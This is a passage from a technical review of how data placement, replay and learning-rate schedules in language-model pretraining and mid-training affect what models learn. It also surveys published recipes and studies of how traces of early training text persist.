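For code, replay alone matched the best mixture. For mathematics and instructions, the model gained more when some of the target data also came earlier. Replay helped most when the first stage contained no target data, and no longer helped when 75 percent of the target data came in that stage.

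Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay helps. It may soften the sudden change of data that makes the loss jump for a few steps, and it may reduce overfitting to a small set of texts. Larger updates may also account for part of the gain in the mid-training runs, because replay raises the learning rate at which the model trains on the target data. If general text fills half of the final stage, that stage has to be twice as long to include the same amount of target data, and the average rate for the target data rises from about 16 to 31 percent of the peak.

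Replay also helped in more realistic fine-tuning of Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. It raised accuracy on a web navigation task by up to 4.5 points and on questions in Basque by up to 2 points. These runs kept the amount of target data fixed and added training steps for the general data, so replay required extra computation.

Kotha and Liang advise developers to publish a copy of the model from before the learning rate decays, because the single WSD schedule worked much better than separate stages. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* supports this advice with experiments on models of 1 and 8 billion parameters.

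### Moving a fixed budget of curated tokens

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) provides the most systematic comparison. Its more than 250 runs keep total training and the number of curated tokens fixed, so starting the curated data earlier always makes it a smaller share of the mixture.

The main model has 630 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate, then continued for another 21 billion tokens under different schedules. Mathematical web pages made up 10, 25 or 47.75 percent of this continuation. The researchers also tested a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, which uses only some parts of the network for each token.

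In the simplest data schedule, the continuation starts with web text alone and then switches to a fixed mixture of web and curated text. If curated tokens make up a share α of the whole continuation and a share γ of the mixture, the mixture must fill the last α/γ of the continuation. For example, if α is 10 percent, the model can train on curated text alone for the last tenth, or on a mixture with 20 percent curated text for the second half.

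The researchers combined these data schedules with three learning-rate schedules, in which the rate stayed constant, fell linearly through the whole continuation, or began to fall when the curated data entered. Both decays ended at 2 percent of the peak. The next table gives the loss on unseen mathematics for the decay through the whole continuation, with a curated budget of 10 percent. The average learning rates in the table are calculated from the schedule.

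| Placement of the curated tokens | Average learning rate for them, as a percentage of the peak | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the mixture throughout | 51 | 1.620 |
| 20% of the mixture in the second half | 27 | 1.611 |
| Everything in the last tenth | 7 | 1.679 |

The middle placement was best. When all the curated data came last, the model trained on it at a very low learning rate. Spreading the curated data over the whole continuation gave it the highest average learning rate, but more of it came early and was followed by more training.

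Under a constant learning rate, the result reversed. Placing all the curated data last gave a loss of 1.542, and lowering the curated share of the final mixture to 80 percent raised the loss to 1.553. The same reversal appeared with the larger curated budgets and in the mixture-of-experts model. The best curated share of the final mixture was 20, 40 and 70 percent for the three budgets under full decay, but always 100 percent under a constant rate.

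This appears to conflict with the code experiment by Bergsma and colleagues, in which the last tenth was the best of the ten positions under linear decay to zero. The results probably differ because of how much of the early updates survived. Their models started from random parameters, and weight decay left less than 1 percent of the first updates by the end. In the shorter continuation, the update-weight formula implies that about 77 percent of the first updates remained. Placing data late therefore helped less there, and the higher learning rate mattered more.

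### When to start the decay

When the learning rate decayed fully, mixing the curated data in earlier worked best, but changing the schedule usually helped more. The following table gives the lowest loss on unseen mathematics for each amount of curated data. In the last three columns, all the curated data came at the end of training.

| Curated share of the continuation | Full decay, best mixture tested | Constant rate | Decay from the start of the curated data | Decay over the last 40% of the curated phase |
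|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.611 | 1.542 | 1.539 | 1.516 |
| 25% | 1.502 | 1.472 | 1.448 | 1.428 |
| 47.75% | 1.419 | 1.422 | 1.383 | 1.369 |

The last column comes from sweeps in which the researchers fixed the data schedule and varied when the decay began. They ran 19 such sweeps across the two models, with different curated budgets and data schedules. In every sweep, the best decay covered only the last 10 to 40 percent of the curated phase. It beat both a constant rate and a decay that began when the curated data was introduced.

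In one sweep with the mixture-of-experts model, the loss was 1.401 when the learning rate decayed over the last 20 percent of the curated phase, compared with 1.429 with no decay, 1.439 with decay from the start of that phase and 1.499 with decay through the whole continuation. Between 10 and 40 percent, the loss changed by less than 0.004, so the starting point mattered little. The best percentages were the same when the researchers replaced mathematics with program code. Two sweeps from earlier checkpoints tested only two intermediate decay lengths, so they support delaying the decay but don't establish precisely when it should start.

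The researchers also tried raising the share of curated data gradually from zero. For the same budget and final mixture, this takes twice as many steps as a sudden switch. The best decay lasted about the same number of steps in both cases, so it covered half the percentage of the longer curated phase. With a delayed decay, the sudden switch usually gave a slightly lower loss. But in the mixture-of-experts model, it briefly disrupted how the network distributed tokens among its experts, which the gradual change largely avoided.

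Putting all the curated data last weakens general ability. When the learning rate stayed constant, or began to decay as the curated data was introduced, the loss on general web text usually rose as the loss on mathematics fell. The experiments measured loss on unseen text, not task performance, so they cannot show how much this trade-off would matter to users.

Kotha and Liang's results do not quite fit the advice to delay the decay. In their runs, the best decay covered 5 to 10 percent of training, while the repeated target data filled only the last 3.1 percent, so the decay began before the target data appeared. The target phase lasted only 32 of 1,024 steps, which may be too few to train at a high learning rate and then lower it. The repetition may also have mattered, since *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* used each curated token at most once.

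### Why the learning rate changes the best placement

The study explains the reversal with a simplified model that has a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Some parameters matter for both general and curated text, some only for general text and some only for curated text. Every update adds random noise to all the parameters, including those the current text does not train.

Changing when the model trains on the curated data affects the final loss only through the parameters that curated text alone trains. Some loss remains if training has not moved these parameters far enough, and noise adds the rest. How far they move depends on the sum of the learning rates over all the curated updates. General text disturbs these parameters, and only later curated updates can correct them.

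With a constant learning rate, the sum of the learning rates over the curated data is the same wherever that data is placed, so placement affects only the noise. Putting the curated data last is best because as much curated training as possible then follows each disturbance.

With a sufficiently strong decay, moving some curated data earlier lets the model learn more from it and remove more of the noise from before that point. In exchange, fewer curated updates remain to remove the noise that comes later. Under additional assumptions about the shape of the bowl, the best plan for a long run starts with general text alone, continues with a mixture and ends with curated text alone. During the middle phase, the curated share is proportional to

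η^(−2(b−1)/(b+1))

where η is the current learning rate and b is a number above 1 that depends on the shape of the bowl. If b is 2, the curated share rises by 59 percent each time the learning rate halves.

The same model explains why the decay should start late. During a long stretch of general text, noise builds up in the parameters that only curated text trains. A high learning rate at the start of the curated phase removes this noise quickly and speeds up learning. A low rate at the end limits new noise when too few updates remain to remove it. The proof applies to long runs with a small amount of curated text.

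In this model, general text only adds noise to the curated-only parameters and never pulls them in a wrong direction. In a real network, both kinds of text compete for many of the same parameters, so general text could erase more of what was learned from curated data than the model predicts. That would be a reason to place curated data somewhat later.

### Data quality and batch size

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, start from a different idea of quality. In their theory, curated text teaches the same thing as ordinary text but with less random error. They keep the learning rate constant and vary the batch size, since a larger batch averages out noise much as a lower learning rate does. Their scaling law for the loss above the unavoidable minimum is, up to constant factors,

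loss ≈ T^(−s) + η ∫ K(T − t) · σ²(t)/b(t) dt

Here T is the length of training, measured as the number of updates times the learning rate, and s is larger for easier problems. The first term is what the model has yet to learn. The second adds up the noise, where σ²(t) is the error in the text at time t and b(t) is the batch size. The factor K gives the share of old noise that remains at the end:

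K(T − t) = (T − t + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β))

The constant β describes how quickly the patterns in the data decline in importance. If β is 2, noise from 99 units of time before the end counts a thousandth as much as noise at the end. The cleanest text should therefore come last when the learning rate and batch size are constant.

If the batch size can also change, the best place for the clean text depends on what limits the model. When noise is the main limit, the best plan increases the batch size over time, and the position of the clean text no longer affects the result. When the number of updates is the main limit, the clean text still works best at the end, with small batches for most of training and larger ones in the final stage.

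For mid-training, Zhu and colleagues recommend reducing the batch size when the curated data is introduced, keeping it small for a while, and raising it near the end. If the curated text has half the error variance of ordinary text, halving the batch size keeps the noise in each update about the same and gives the model twice as many updates from the same text. Like a delayed learning-rate decay, this schedule lets the model learn strongly from the curated data at first and reduces noise only near the end.

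A mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, mid-trained on 108 billion tokens, averaged 1.70 points higher on benchmarks with the recipe than with WSD and 2.98 points higher than with cosine decay. On a public mixture of mathematics and code, the recipe beat the best alternative by 3.27 points in a model with 600 million parameters and by 5.25 points in the mixture-of-experts model. These comparisons varied the training schedule but not the position of the curated data, so they support the theory's advice on batch size more directly than its advice on placement.

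### Which placement won under each schedule

The table below lists direct comparisons of where curated data was placed in training. Li and colleagues compared adding extra curated data at the end with leaving the mixture unchanged, so their runs also differed in the total amount of curated data.

| Learning-rate schedule | Placement with the better result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Best text last | Luo and colleagues |
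| WSD, down to about a third of the peak | Best text last | Luo and colleagues |
| WSD, down to near zero | Little difference between sorted and random order | Luo and colleagues |
| Cosine, down to near zero | Random order by loss, best text last by benchmark score | Luo and colleagues |
| Constant, or a decay that starts when the curated data enters or later | All curated data last | *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* |
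| Linear decay through the whole continuation | Curated data earlier, mixed with general text | *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* |
| WSD, with a decay over the last 10% | Target data late but mixed with general text, and partly earlier for mathematics and instructions | Kotha and Liang |
| Cosine | Target data spread evenly | Kotha and Liang |
| WSD, with a decay over the last 10% | Extra curated data at the end | Li and colleagues |
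| Cosine | Unchanged mixture, by a slight margin | Li and colleagues |

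## What developers put in the final phase of pretraining

In developers' published recipes, the final phase ranges from 40 million to 5 trillion tokens. The contents vary less, and most recent mixtures combine filtered web pages with large amounts of mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, much of it written by other language models. It is hard to tell how much the phase as a whole adds, because developers usually change the data and the learning rate together.

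### Recent recipes

The first stage of mid-training for the model Beam used 45 percent coding data, 30 percent science and mathematics, 15 percent general knowledge, and 10 percent high-quality text replayed from pretraining, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The coding data included work in a terminal, where a user types commands, to prepare the model for later training as an agent.

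Replay made up a much larger share of the mid-training data for two models from the Japanese project LLM-jp. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes 1.26 trillion tokens of mid-training, half of them from the pretraining mixture. After a short warmup, the learning rate stayed constant until the last 210 billion tokens, when it fell gradually to zero. The decay covered a sixth of the phase, within the 10 to 40 percent range that worked best in the experiments on delayed decay.

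Some developers organize mid-training by text length. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on a model for mathematics and web search, describes three stages with maximum sequence lengths of about 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. Sequences of up to 16,000 tokens still supplied 75 percent of the 240 billion tokens in the second stage and 71 percent of the 181 billion in the third. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller phase of about 60 billion tokens, made up of 40 percent reasoning data, 30 percent code and agent data, and 30 percent general chat.

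Nvidia uses much longer final phases. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety and then 5 trillion chosen for quality. In the second phase, the share of filtered and synthetic web pages fell from about 49 to 38 percent, and filtered PDF documents got more weight. The learning rate fell to 1 percent of its peak over the same 5 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) report a decay of the same length for two smaller models, each trained on 25 trillion tokens.

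The timing of the learning rate decay in Nemotron 3 Ultra was partly an accident. The loss began to rise at around 16 trillion tokens. The developers never found the cause, but the problem eased when they went back to the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens and started the decay immediately. They then shortened the planned run to 20 trillion tokens. Practical constraints also affected the timing in the open project Marin's model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers began a decay when their main data set was running out, returned to a high learning rate when they had more time, and began a second decay when that time ran short.

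*Olmo 3* lists every source in its mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens. Web pages make up 27 percent, code 20 percent, mathematics 19 percent, questions and answers 14 percent, worked reasoning 8 percent, instructions 6 percent and scientific PDFs 5 percent. About 57 percent of the tokens come from sources that the developers label as synthetic. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the larger of the two, they ran mid-training twice in parallel and merged the results.

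Alibaba changed the data and the learning rate together when training Qwen3 (2025), as Nvidia did with its models. According to *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, Qwen3's reasoning stage had larger shares of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data, and a faster learning-rate decay.

Feng and colleagues (2024) tried different starting points for a phase of high-quality data and, according to Bergsma and colleagues, got the best results when it filled the last 40 percent of training. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the curated mixture filled only the last 5.7 percent. Bergsma and colleagues found that both phases coincided with the low part of the TREC they predicted for each run. Nvidia adopted Feng and colleagues' two-phase plan for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

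The next table compares the recipes whose final phase has a known length and a known share of the run. Marin's entry covers its second decay.

| Model | Tokens in the phase | Share of the run | Main sources | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 5 trillion | 25% | Filtered and synthetic web pages (38%), PDFs, code, mathematics, instruction-like text | In a trial on a smaller model, added legal data raised the score on legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7 |
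| *Olmo 3* | 100 billion | Just under 2% | Synthetic text of several kinds (57%), web pages (27%), code | Improvement in all the targeted skills |
| Marin 8B | 1.34 trillion | 11% | Web pages (70%), papers, code, mathematics, instructions | GSM8K rose from 50.9 to 61.3 after the first decay, but with 6.3 trillion other tokens in between |
| OLMo 2 1B | 50 billion | 1.2% | High-quality text, mathematics (21%) | Higher scores on many benchmarks |
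| Llama 3 405B | 40 million | 0.0003% | Extra high-quality text | Negligible in a test with benchmark training questions |

None of these figures isolates the effect of the curated data in the full run. In *MiniLingua*, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) describe a small European model whose loss dropped sharply in the last 10 percent of pretraining, when high-quality text made up 30 percent of the mixture. They attribute the drop to this text, but the learning rate fell to zero over the same steps, which lowers the loss even when the data stays the same. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a Tamil language model, gives a more cautious explanation of a similar drop at the start of the model's final 6.5 billion tokens. The learning rate, mixture and text length all changed at that point, so the loss curve cannot show how much each contributed.

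### How developers choose the text

Developers usually begin with a quality classifier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 family, describes two kinds. The first is a fast classifier trained to recognize text that Wikipedia would cite. To build the second, Meta wrote a description of quality and had the chat version of Llama 2 judge whether sample pages met it. Meta then trained a smaller model on those judgments, so that it could score the whole collection with less compute. Meta used these classifiers to select web pages for Llama 3's pretraining in general. A final phase often uses a stricter selection, such as the high-quality subset of web pages in *Olmo 3*.

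Developers choose some data by its source. In Marin's second decay, the curated part of the mixture included scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and StackExchange posts, all upsampled five times. Aksenova and colleagues collected news, books, subtitles, encyclopedias, government documents and speech transcripts. Even a trusted source can have a tiny share of the mixture. Marin's two versions of Wikipedia together made up only 0.6 percent.

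Developers use synthetic rewriting to turn existing text into a more useful form. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a language model extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and wrote a question about each one. Another model wrote 5.4 million summaries of court cases. The Olmo 3 mixture includes 5.9 billion tokens of flashcards made from Reddit posts and 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia. The final phase can therefore include facts from a page without its original wording. Beam's developers used several open models to clean, rewrite and check their data so that the quirks of one model would not dominate the mixture.

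Rewriting web text does not always make it better training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares real, synthetic and mixed web text for mid-training Steerling-8B. The real text worked best, so the developers used it for the natural-language part of their mixture.

Instruction-like text gives the model practice with the kinds of requests it will receive as an assistant. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of models that apply the same layers repeatedly, uses this format for all 100 billion mid-training tokens. The loss covers only the response tokens, so the model gets no direct training in predicting the instructions. Small details of such data can matter. Models trained on early versions of the Laguna mixture sometimes skipped their reasoning or replaced it with nonsense when no tools were available. The developers found it critical to adjust properties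 such as the number of turns in each example.

### Trial anneals

Developers can test a data source without training a whole model on it. In a trial anneal, they take a partly trained model, lower its learning rate over a short run that includes the new source, and measure its performance. For Llama 3, Meta started from a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters. The learning rate fell to zero over 40 billion tokens, 30 percent from the new source and 70 percent from the usual mixture. Meta notes that Blakeney and colleagues (2024) had also found such runs useful for judging small, specialized data sets.

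The developers of Olmo 3 tested candidate sources in smaller trials, which they call microanneals. They trained on 5 billion tokens from the source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone to control for the improvement that comes from the falling learning rate. They then tested promising sources in full runs of 100 billion tokens, because a source that helps when it makes up half of a small mixture may add little at 1 percent of a large one. They carried out five main rounds of these larger tests and gave the resulting models some post-training to check that the gains lasted.

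Steerling-8B's developers compared four whole data mixtures in runs of 10 billion tokens each. Only one improved the model on every benchmark, and they based the final mixture of 150 billion tokens on it.

In Marin's trials, replacing 30 percent of the usual mixture with sources reputed to be high quality, such as scientific papers or Wikipedia, lowered the loss on similar text, but the models did worse on benchmarks than a control trained only on the usual mixture. The best results came from replacing 15 percent with these sources and another 15 percent with instruction data from FLAN. Replacing 30 percent with FLAN data alone also gave worse results than the control. The developers suggest that ordinary web pages contain more multiple-choice questions and similar material than papers do, so replacing them gives models less practice with the test format.

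Nvidia's trials produced some large gains. They used 100 billion tokens each and added new data sets to partly trained Nemotron models:

| Added data | Test | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws, court cases and contracts, with questions about them | LegalBench, a set of legal tasks | 64.6 | 74.7 |
| Factual questions about Wikipedia articles | SimpleQA, in a multiple-choice version | 40.2 | 50.2 |
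| New questions modeled on benchmark training sets | GPQA, difficult science questions | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| The same new questions | MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 64.8 | 66.6 |

The added data resembles the tests in subject or format, although the developers did not use the test questions to create it. The gains therefore probably come from both new knowledge and practice at answering that type of question.

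A trial can also estimate how much of a source is enough. In *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) annealed Olmo 3 7B on about 12 billion tokens and replaced between 0 and 20 percent of the English text with German translations. The average score on four German tests was 45.4 percent without German text, 47.9 percent with a 5 percent share and 49.9 percent with a 20 percent share. The English average hardly changed. The 5 percent share, about 600 million tokens, produced more than half of the gain from the 20 percent share, about 2.4 billion tokens. They tested each share in only one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

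All these trials favor text that improves scores on the chosen tests, which mostly cover mathematics, code, reasoning and factual knowledge. A trial will not show the value of an essay or a local history if no test measures what a model would learn from it.

### Position and concentration

When developers move a data source from being spread across the whole run to the final phase, the model has less time to forget it, and the source also fills more of each batch.

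Suppose a source contains 1 billion tokens and the model trains on it once. If the source is spread over a run of 5 trillion tokens, it makes up 0.02 percent of the data, and a batch of 4 million tokens contains on average 800 tokens from it, less than one typical web page. If the source is placed in a final phase of 50 billion tokens, it makes up 2 percent of that phase's data, and a batch of the same size contains on average 80,000 tokens from it.

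According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of tests for training data, OLMo 2's final phase of pretraining included 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics data, which made up 20.8 percent of the 50-billion-token mixture. The same data would have made up less than 0.3 percent of the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining that came before.

Concentrating a source into fewer steps puts related texts closer together, so the model has less time to forget one before it reads the next. If the hypothesis of Chang and colleagues about a learnability threshold is right, this could determine whether the model ever learns a rare fact. Higher concentration does not by itself give a source more total weight. In the example with 1 billion tokens, the model reads the same text in both cases, and the hundredfold larger share lasts for only a hundredth as many steps. If every step had the same update weight, the source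 would get 0.02 percent of the total either way.

Placing a source later in training can raise its total weight. The Nemotron 3 Super run had a peak learning rate of 0.00045, a weight decay of 0.1 and about 993,000 steps. With the run's learning-rate decay schedule, the update-weight formula gives the last fifth of training about 95 percent of the total weight. A source placed entirely in that fifth would get almost five times the weight it would get if spread evenly over the run. This estimate leaves out minimizer drift, which would favor late text even more, and the influence of early training on every later update.

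Many recipes also repeat some texts, which is a separate advantage from placing them late. Marin upsampled some sources five or ten times in its second decay. The Olmo 3 mid-training mixture reuses filtered web pages and PDFs from the pretraining data, so the model may see a selected page again near the end of training. The experiments with repeated papers showed that the gain from a text grows almost in proportion to the number of extra copies. A text in the final phase can therefore benefit from late position, closer spacing and more repeats at once, and a higher score at the end of the phase does not show which of these mattered.

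### Why Llama 3 405B gained nothing from benchmark questions

Meta annealed two Llama 3 models on the training questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, then tested them on separate validation questions. The model with 8 billion parameters improved by 24.0 percent on GSM8K and 6.4 percent on MATH, but the improvements in the model with 405 billion parameters were negligible.

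The developers concluded that their largest model had strong reasoning skills and could learn from examples in a prompt, so it did not need training questions from the same tests. They kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the annealing data for the released models so that the scores would reflect more general ability. By contrast, the mid-training mixture in *Closing the Loop* contains the training sets of GSM8K, MATH and the reading test DROP, although its developers removed documents that overlapped with the test questions.

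Bergsma and colleagues explain the Llama result by the short length of the final phase. The learning rate of the 405-billion-parameter model fell from 0.0000008 to zero over the last 40 million tokens, which is only about three steps with batches of 16 million tokens. The Llama 3 report gives the same figures. The peak learning rate was 100 times higher, at 0.00008. Since the size of an AdamW update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, all the steps in this phase together would move the parameters only about an eightieth as far as one step at the peak rate, so the model could hardly learn anything from them.

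However, these figures describe the released model's final phase, which contained no benchmark training sets, so the test with GSM8K and MATH questions must have been a separate run. The report does not give that run's length or learning rate, but it does say that the smaller models had similar training recipes. If the 8-billion-parameter model had trained on the questions for only a few steps at a similarly low rate, it could not plausibly have improved by 24 percent. The explanation therefore works only if the larger model's test was much shorter than the smaller model's or used a much lower learning rate.

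The figure of 40 million tokens may be a misprint. The developers averaged several checkpoints from the annealing phase, which would make little sense if the phase had only three steps. Their trial anneals on the smaller model lasted 40 billion tokens, a thousand times as long. At that length, the larger model's final phase would have had about 2,500 steps.

Meta's explanation is plausible for GSM8K, where the larger model scored 96.8 percent and had little room to improve. It is less convincing for MATH, where the model scored 73.8 percent. Both scores were measured after post-training, so they only roughly indicate what the model could do before annealing. To distinguish between the two explanations, Meta would have to train both models on the same questions for the same number of tokens at comparable learning rates. The report describes no such comparison, so the result is weak evidence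 that large models gain nothing from late data.

### Mixtures that developers do not publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the data mixtures of their leading models. Aksenova and colleagues note that Google has also not disclosed the data set that supplied the 2 trillion training tokens for Gemma 3 1B, one of its smaller open models. Some developers publish only broad categories of data, as in the Laguna report. According to Li and colleagues, developers rarely state in public reports whether they included instruction data in pretraining.

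As a result, outsiders do not know how long the final phase of a leading model's pretraining lasts, how far the learning rate falls during it, or how much ordinary web text it contains. Published recipes vary too widely to narrow this down much. Web pages made up 70 percent of the mixture in Marin's second decay, 38 percent in the second phase of Nemotron 3 Ultra and 27 percent in Olmo 3's mid-training, and those phases covered between 2 and 25 percent of their training runs.

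## What survives from text read early

Even Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had an unusually long final phase, was trained on three quarters of its text before that phase began. A model probably retains little of any one early document, but early text may also change what the model learns from all the text that follows, an effect that forgetting curves cannot show.

### Reading the training order from a finished model

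Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted a test that lets developers prove that someone else's model derives from their own. Their paper, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compares a language model to a palimpsest, a parchment that a scribe scraped clean and wrote on again, often leaving the old writing faintly legible. In a language model, later training text weakens the traces of earlier text.

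The tester needs a record of the order in which the original model read its data. The tester takes a large random sample of those texts, measures how probable the suspect model finds each one, and checks whether texts from later in the run tend to be more probable. As in the stronger membership tests, it helps to subtract the score of a reference model, here one that has no connection with the run:

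score(x) = log p_suspect(x) − log p_reference(x)

The developer shuffled the data, so an unrelated model has no reason to favor the later texts. The test statistic is the rank correlation ρ between score and training position. For n texts,

t = ρ · √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and a standard table converts t into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong. If ρ is 0.01, a sample of 10,000 texts gives t = 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is no evidence at all. A million texts give t = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

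The correlations that Kuditipudi and colleagues measured were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, training position explains only 1 percent of the variation in rank, so the method is useless for detecting a single document. It is very sensitive over many documents, and for more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test also indicated that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model labeled as deduplicated had trained on the original Pile. Lesci and colleagues had left the same model out of their analysis because they doubted its recorded data order.

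The strongest evidence on early text comes from models that kept training long after reading it. A Pythia checkpoint from step 140,000 still reflected the order of texts from the first 70,000 steps (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁶). The model had read about 147 billion tokens since then, while the line that Chang and colleagues fitted to OLMo 7B reaches zero after 105 billion. A falling learning rate might explain why the order was still detectable. That explanation is less convincing for two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, which still showed the order of their first epoch after another 544 billion and 2.3 trillion tokens. Detecting the order took 64 million and 256 million tokens of queries, respectively.

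These results are good evidence that some of the gain from reading a text lasts beyond the point where the fitted line reaches zero. They do not show that the very first texts left a trace, because the correlation would also appear if only the last tenth of the first epoch were still slightly more probable than the rest.

The traces are much harder to find in text that a model writes. Kuditipudi and colleagues counted the eight-token sequences that the output of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model shared with each of its first 100,000 training batches. With 19.2 million tokens of output from the checkpoint at step 100,000, the median p-value was 0.00026. After 43,000 more training steps, the median was 0.29, which is consistent with chance.

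A second method, which needs far less output, compares the suspect text with models that repeated the last part of training in a different order. Using three existing versions of OLMo 2 7B that had read the same final 50 billion tokens in different orders, the researchers got a median p-value of 0.0014 from 640 tokens. That result concerns text read late in training, however, and in small models the method lost its power after fine-tuning on as little as 1 percent of the original amount of data.

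### How recently a model learned about a name

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for training order in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of questions and answers, one after another, for five epochs each. The questions were about 16,000 famous people, each appearing in only one set. The researchers replaced every name with an invented alias so the model could not draw on what it had learned in pretraining.

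The researchers then asked the model a kind of question it had not seen in fine-tuning, such as what an alias meant, and recorded the activations. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that separate two groups of activations with a flat boundary, on 80 percent of the aliases and tested them on the other 20 percent. The probes separated aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. Neighboring sets were harder to separate, especially the older ones. In a suitable projection, the average activations of the six sets lay along a line in training order, with the widest gaps between the most recent sets.

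In follow-up experiments, training the model on an old set again moved that set to the recent end of the line, so a set's position does not show when the model first trained on its names. Training on one set for 15 epochs instead of 5 also pushed it towards the recent end. The researchers then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together. Although every set was then equally recent, the probes still separated the first from the last with about 63 percent accuracy.

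One possible explanation is that the activations reflect how strongly the model has learned about a name, which would depend on how recently and how often it saw the name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested simple versions of this idea by matching the two groups on measures of confidence and on the size and spread of the activations. The probes mostly kept their accuracy, so the cause remains unclear.

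The model kept a lasting sign of when it learned about a name, but retained almost nothing about when it read a particular training example. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified the stage in which the model had read a given question only about 60 percent of the time, and this signal vanished after mixed training.

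The six stages lasted only about 2,500 steps altogether, with 64,000 examples, five epochs and batches of 128. The learning rate was constant, and there was no weight decay to shrink old updates. Because the lines from separate runs were nearly parallel, the researchers suspected that the direction already existed in the pretrained model. They left the order of pretraining data for future work.

### Texts that seem forgotten and return

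A text may also become easier for a model to reproduce long after the model last read it. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) followed texts that two open models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, had read once, early in training. They kept only texts that compress poorly, because a model can often continue a repetitive text without remembering it. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 32 tokens of a text and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the 64 tokens it generated next into the real ones.

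Between steps 10,000 and 43,000 of the Pythia run, this distance fluctuated for individual texts, but its average showed no trend. Texts became easier to reproduce about as often as they became harder. The model failed to reproduce some texts at step 10,000 that counted as memorized by step 19,000, even though it had not read them again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. They report that adding random noise to the parameters can also recover such texts, and suggest that later training affects a stable memory much as random noise does.

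The stable average may be misleading. The great majority of the texts were not memorized at either of the first two checkpoints, so the average mostly describes texts that the model could never recite. The measurements also begin at step 10,000, possibly after the steepest part of the decline.

The returning texts need a comparison with a model that never read them. One published example is a website disclaimer telling readers to check product claims with the "manufacturer, provider or party in question", a phrase the model could have learned from other disclaimers. The researchers repeated their analysis without texts that shared 30 or more tokens with another training example, but this would not exclude texts that share only shorter stock phrases.

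Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) report a clearer case of recovery in *Reawakening knowledge*. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten updates per article, and repeated the sequence five times. During the second round, the loss on the first article rose as the model trained on others, but peaked around the sixtieth article and then started to fall. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten.

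They measure this anticipatory recovery as

recovery = (peak loss − loss just before rereading) / (peak loss − loss just after the previous reading)

For example, if the loss is 1.0 after a reading, climbs to 2.0, then falls to 1.4 before the next reading, the recovery is 0.6. The effect was stronger in larger models, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the articles in each round.

The model never saw two articles together, so it could not have learned the sequence directly. The researchers found preliminary evidence that the model came to represent neighboring articles similarly, so that training on one also helped with the other. When they reversed part of the sequence, training on an article helped with the one before it nearly as much as with the one after it. Ordinary pretraining has no fixed cycle, so early documents will not recover this way. The experiment shows that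 a model's loss on a text can rise while the model still holds information about it that training on other texts will restore.

### Two exceptions to forgetting

Jagielski and colleagues, whose fading curves describe the usual case, also constructed two cases in which an early example remains detectable indefinitely.

The first uses k-means, which sorts points into a fixed number of groups. It assigns each point to the nearest group center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats. The researchers drew points from three clusters on a line, around −1, 0.03 and 1, but allowed only two groups, so the method had to merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbors. They started it with ten points from each outer cluster and, in some trials, one point from the middle cluster, at −0.01. They then gave it 100 new points from each cluster.

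Ignoring random scatter, the centers start at −1 and 1 without the extra point, and the boundary between the groups is at 0. Most of the middle cluster lies to the right of 0 and joins the right-hand group. When the extra point is included, it is slightly closer to −1 than to 1, so it joins the left-hand group and pulls that center to −0.91. The boundary moves to 0.045, which puts most of the middle cluster on the left. After the whole cluster has joined, the left-hand center is at about −0.51, and more data of the same kind will not change the grouping. An observer could tell from the final result, with 97 percent accuracy, whether the extra point had been present.

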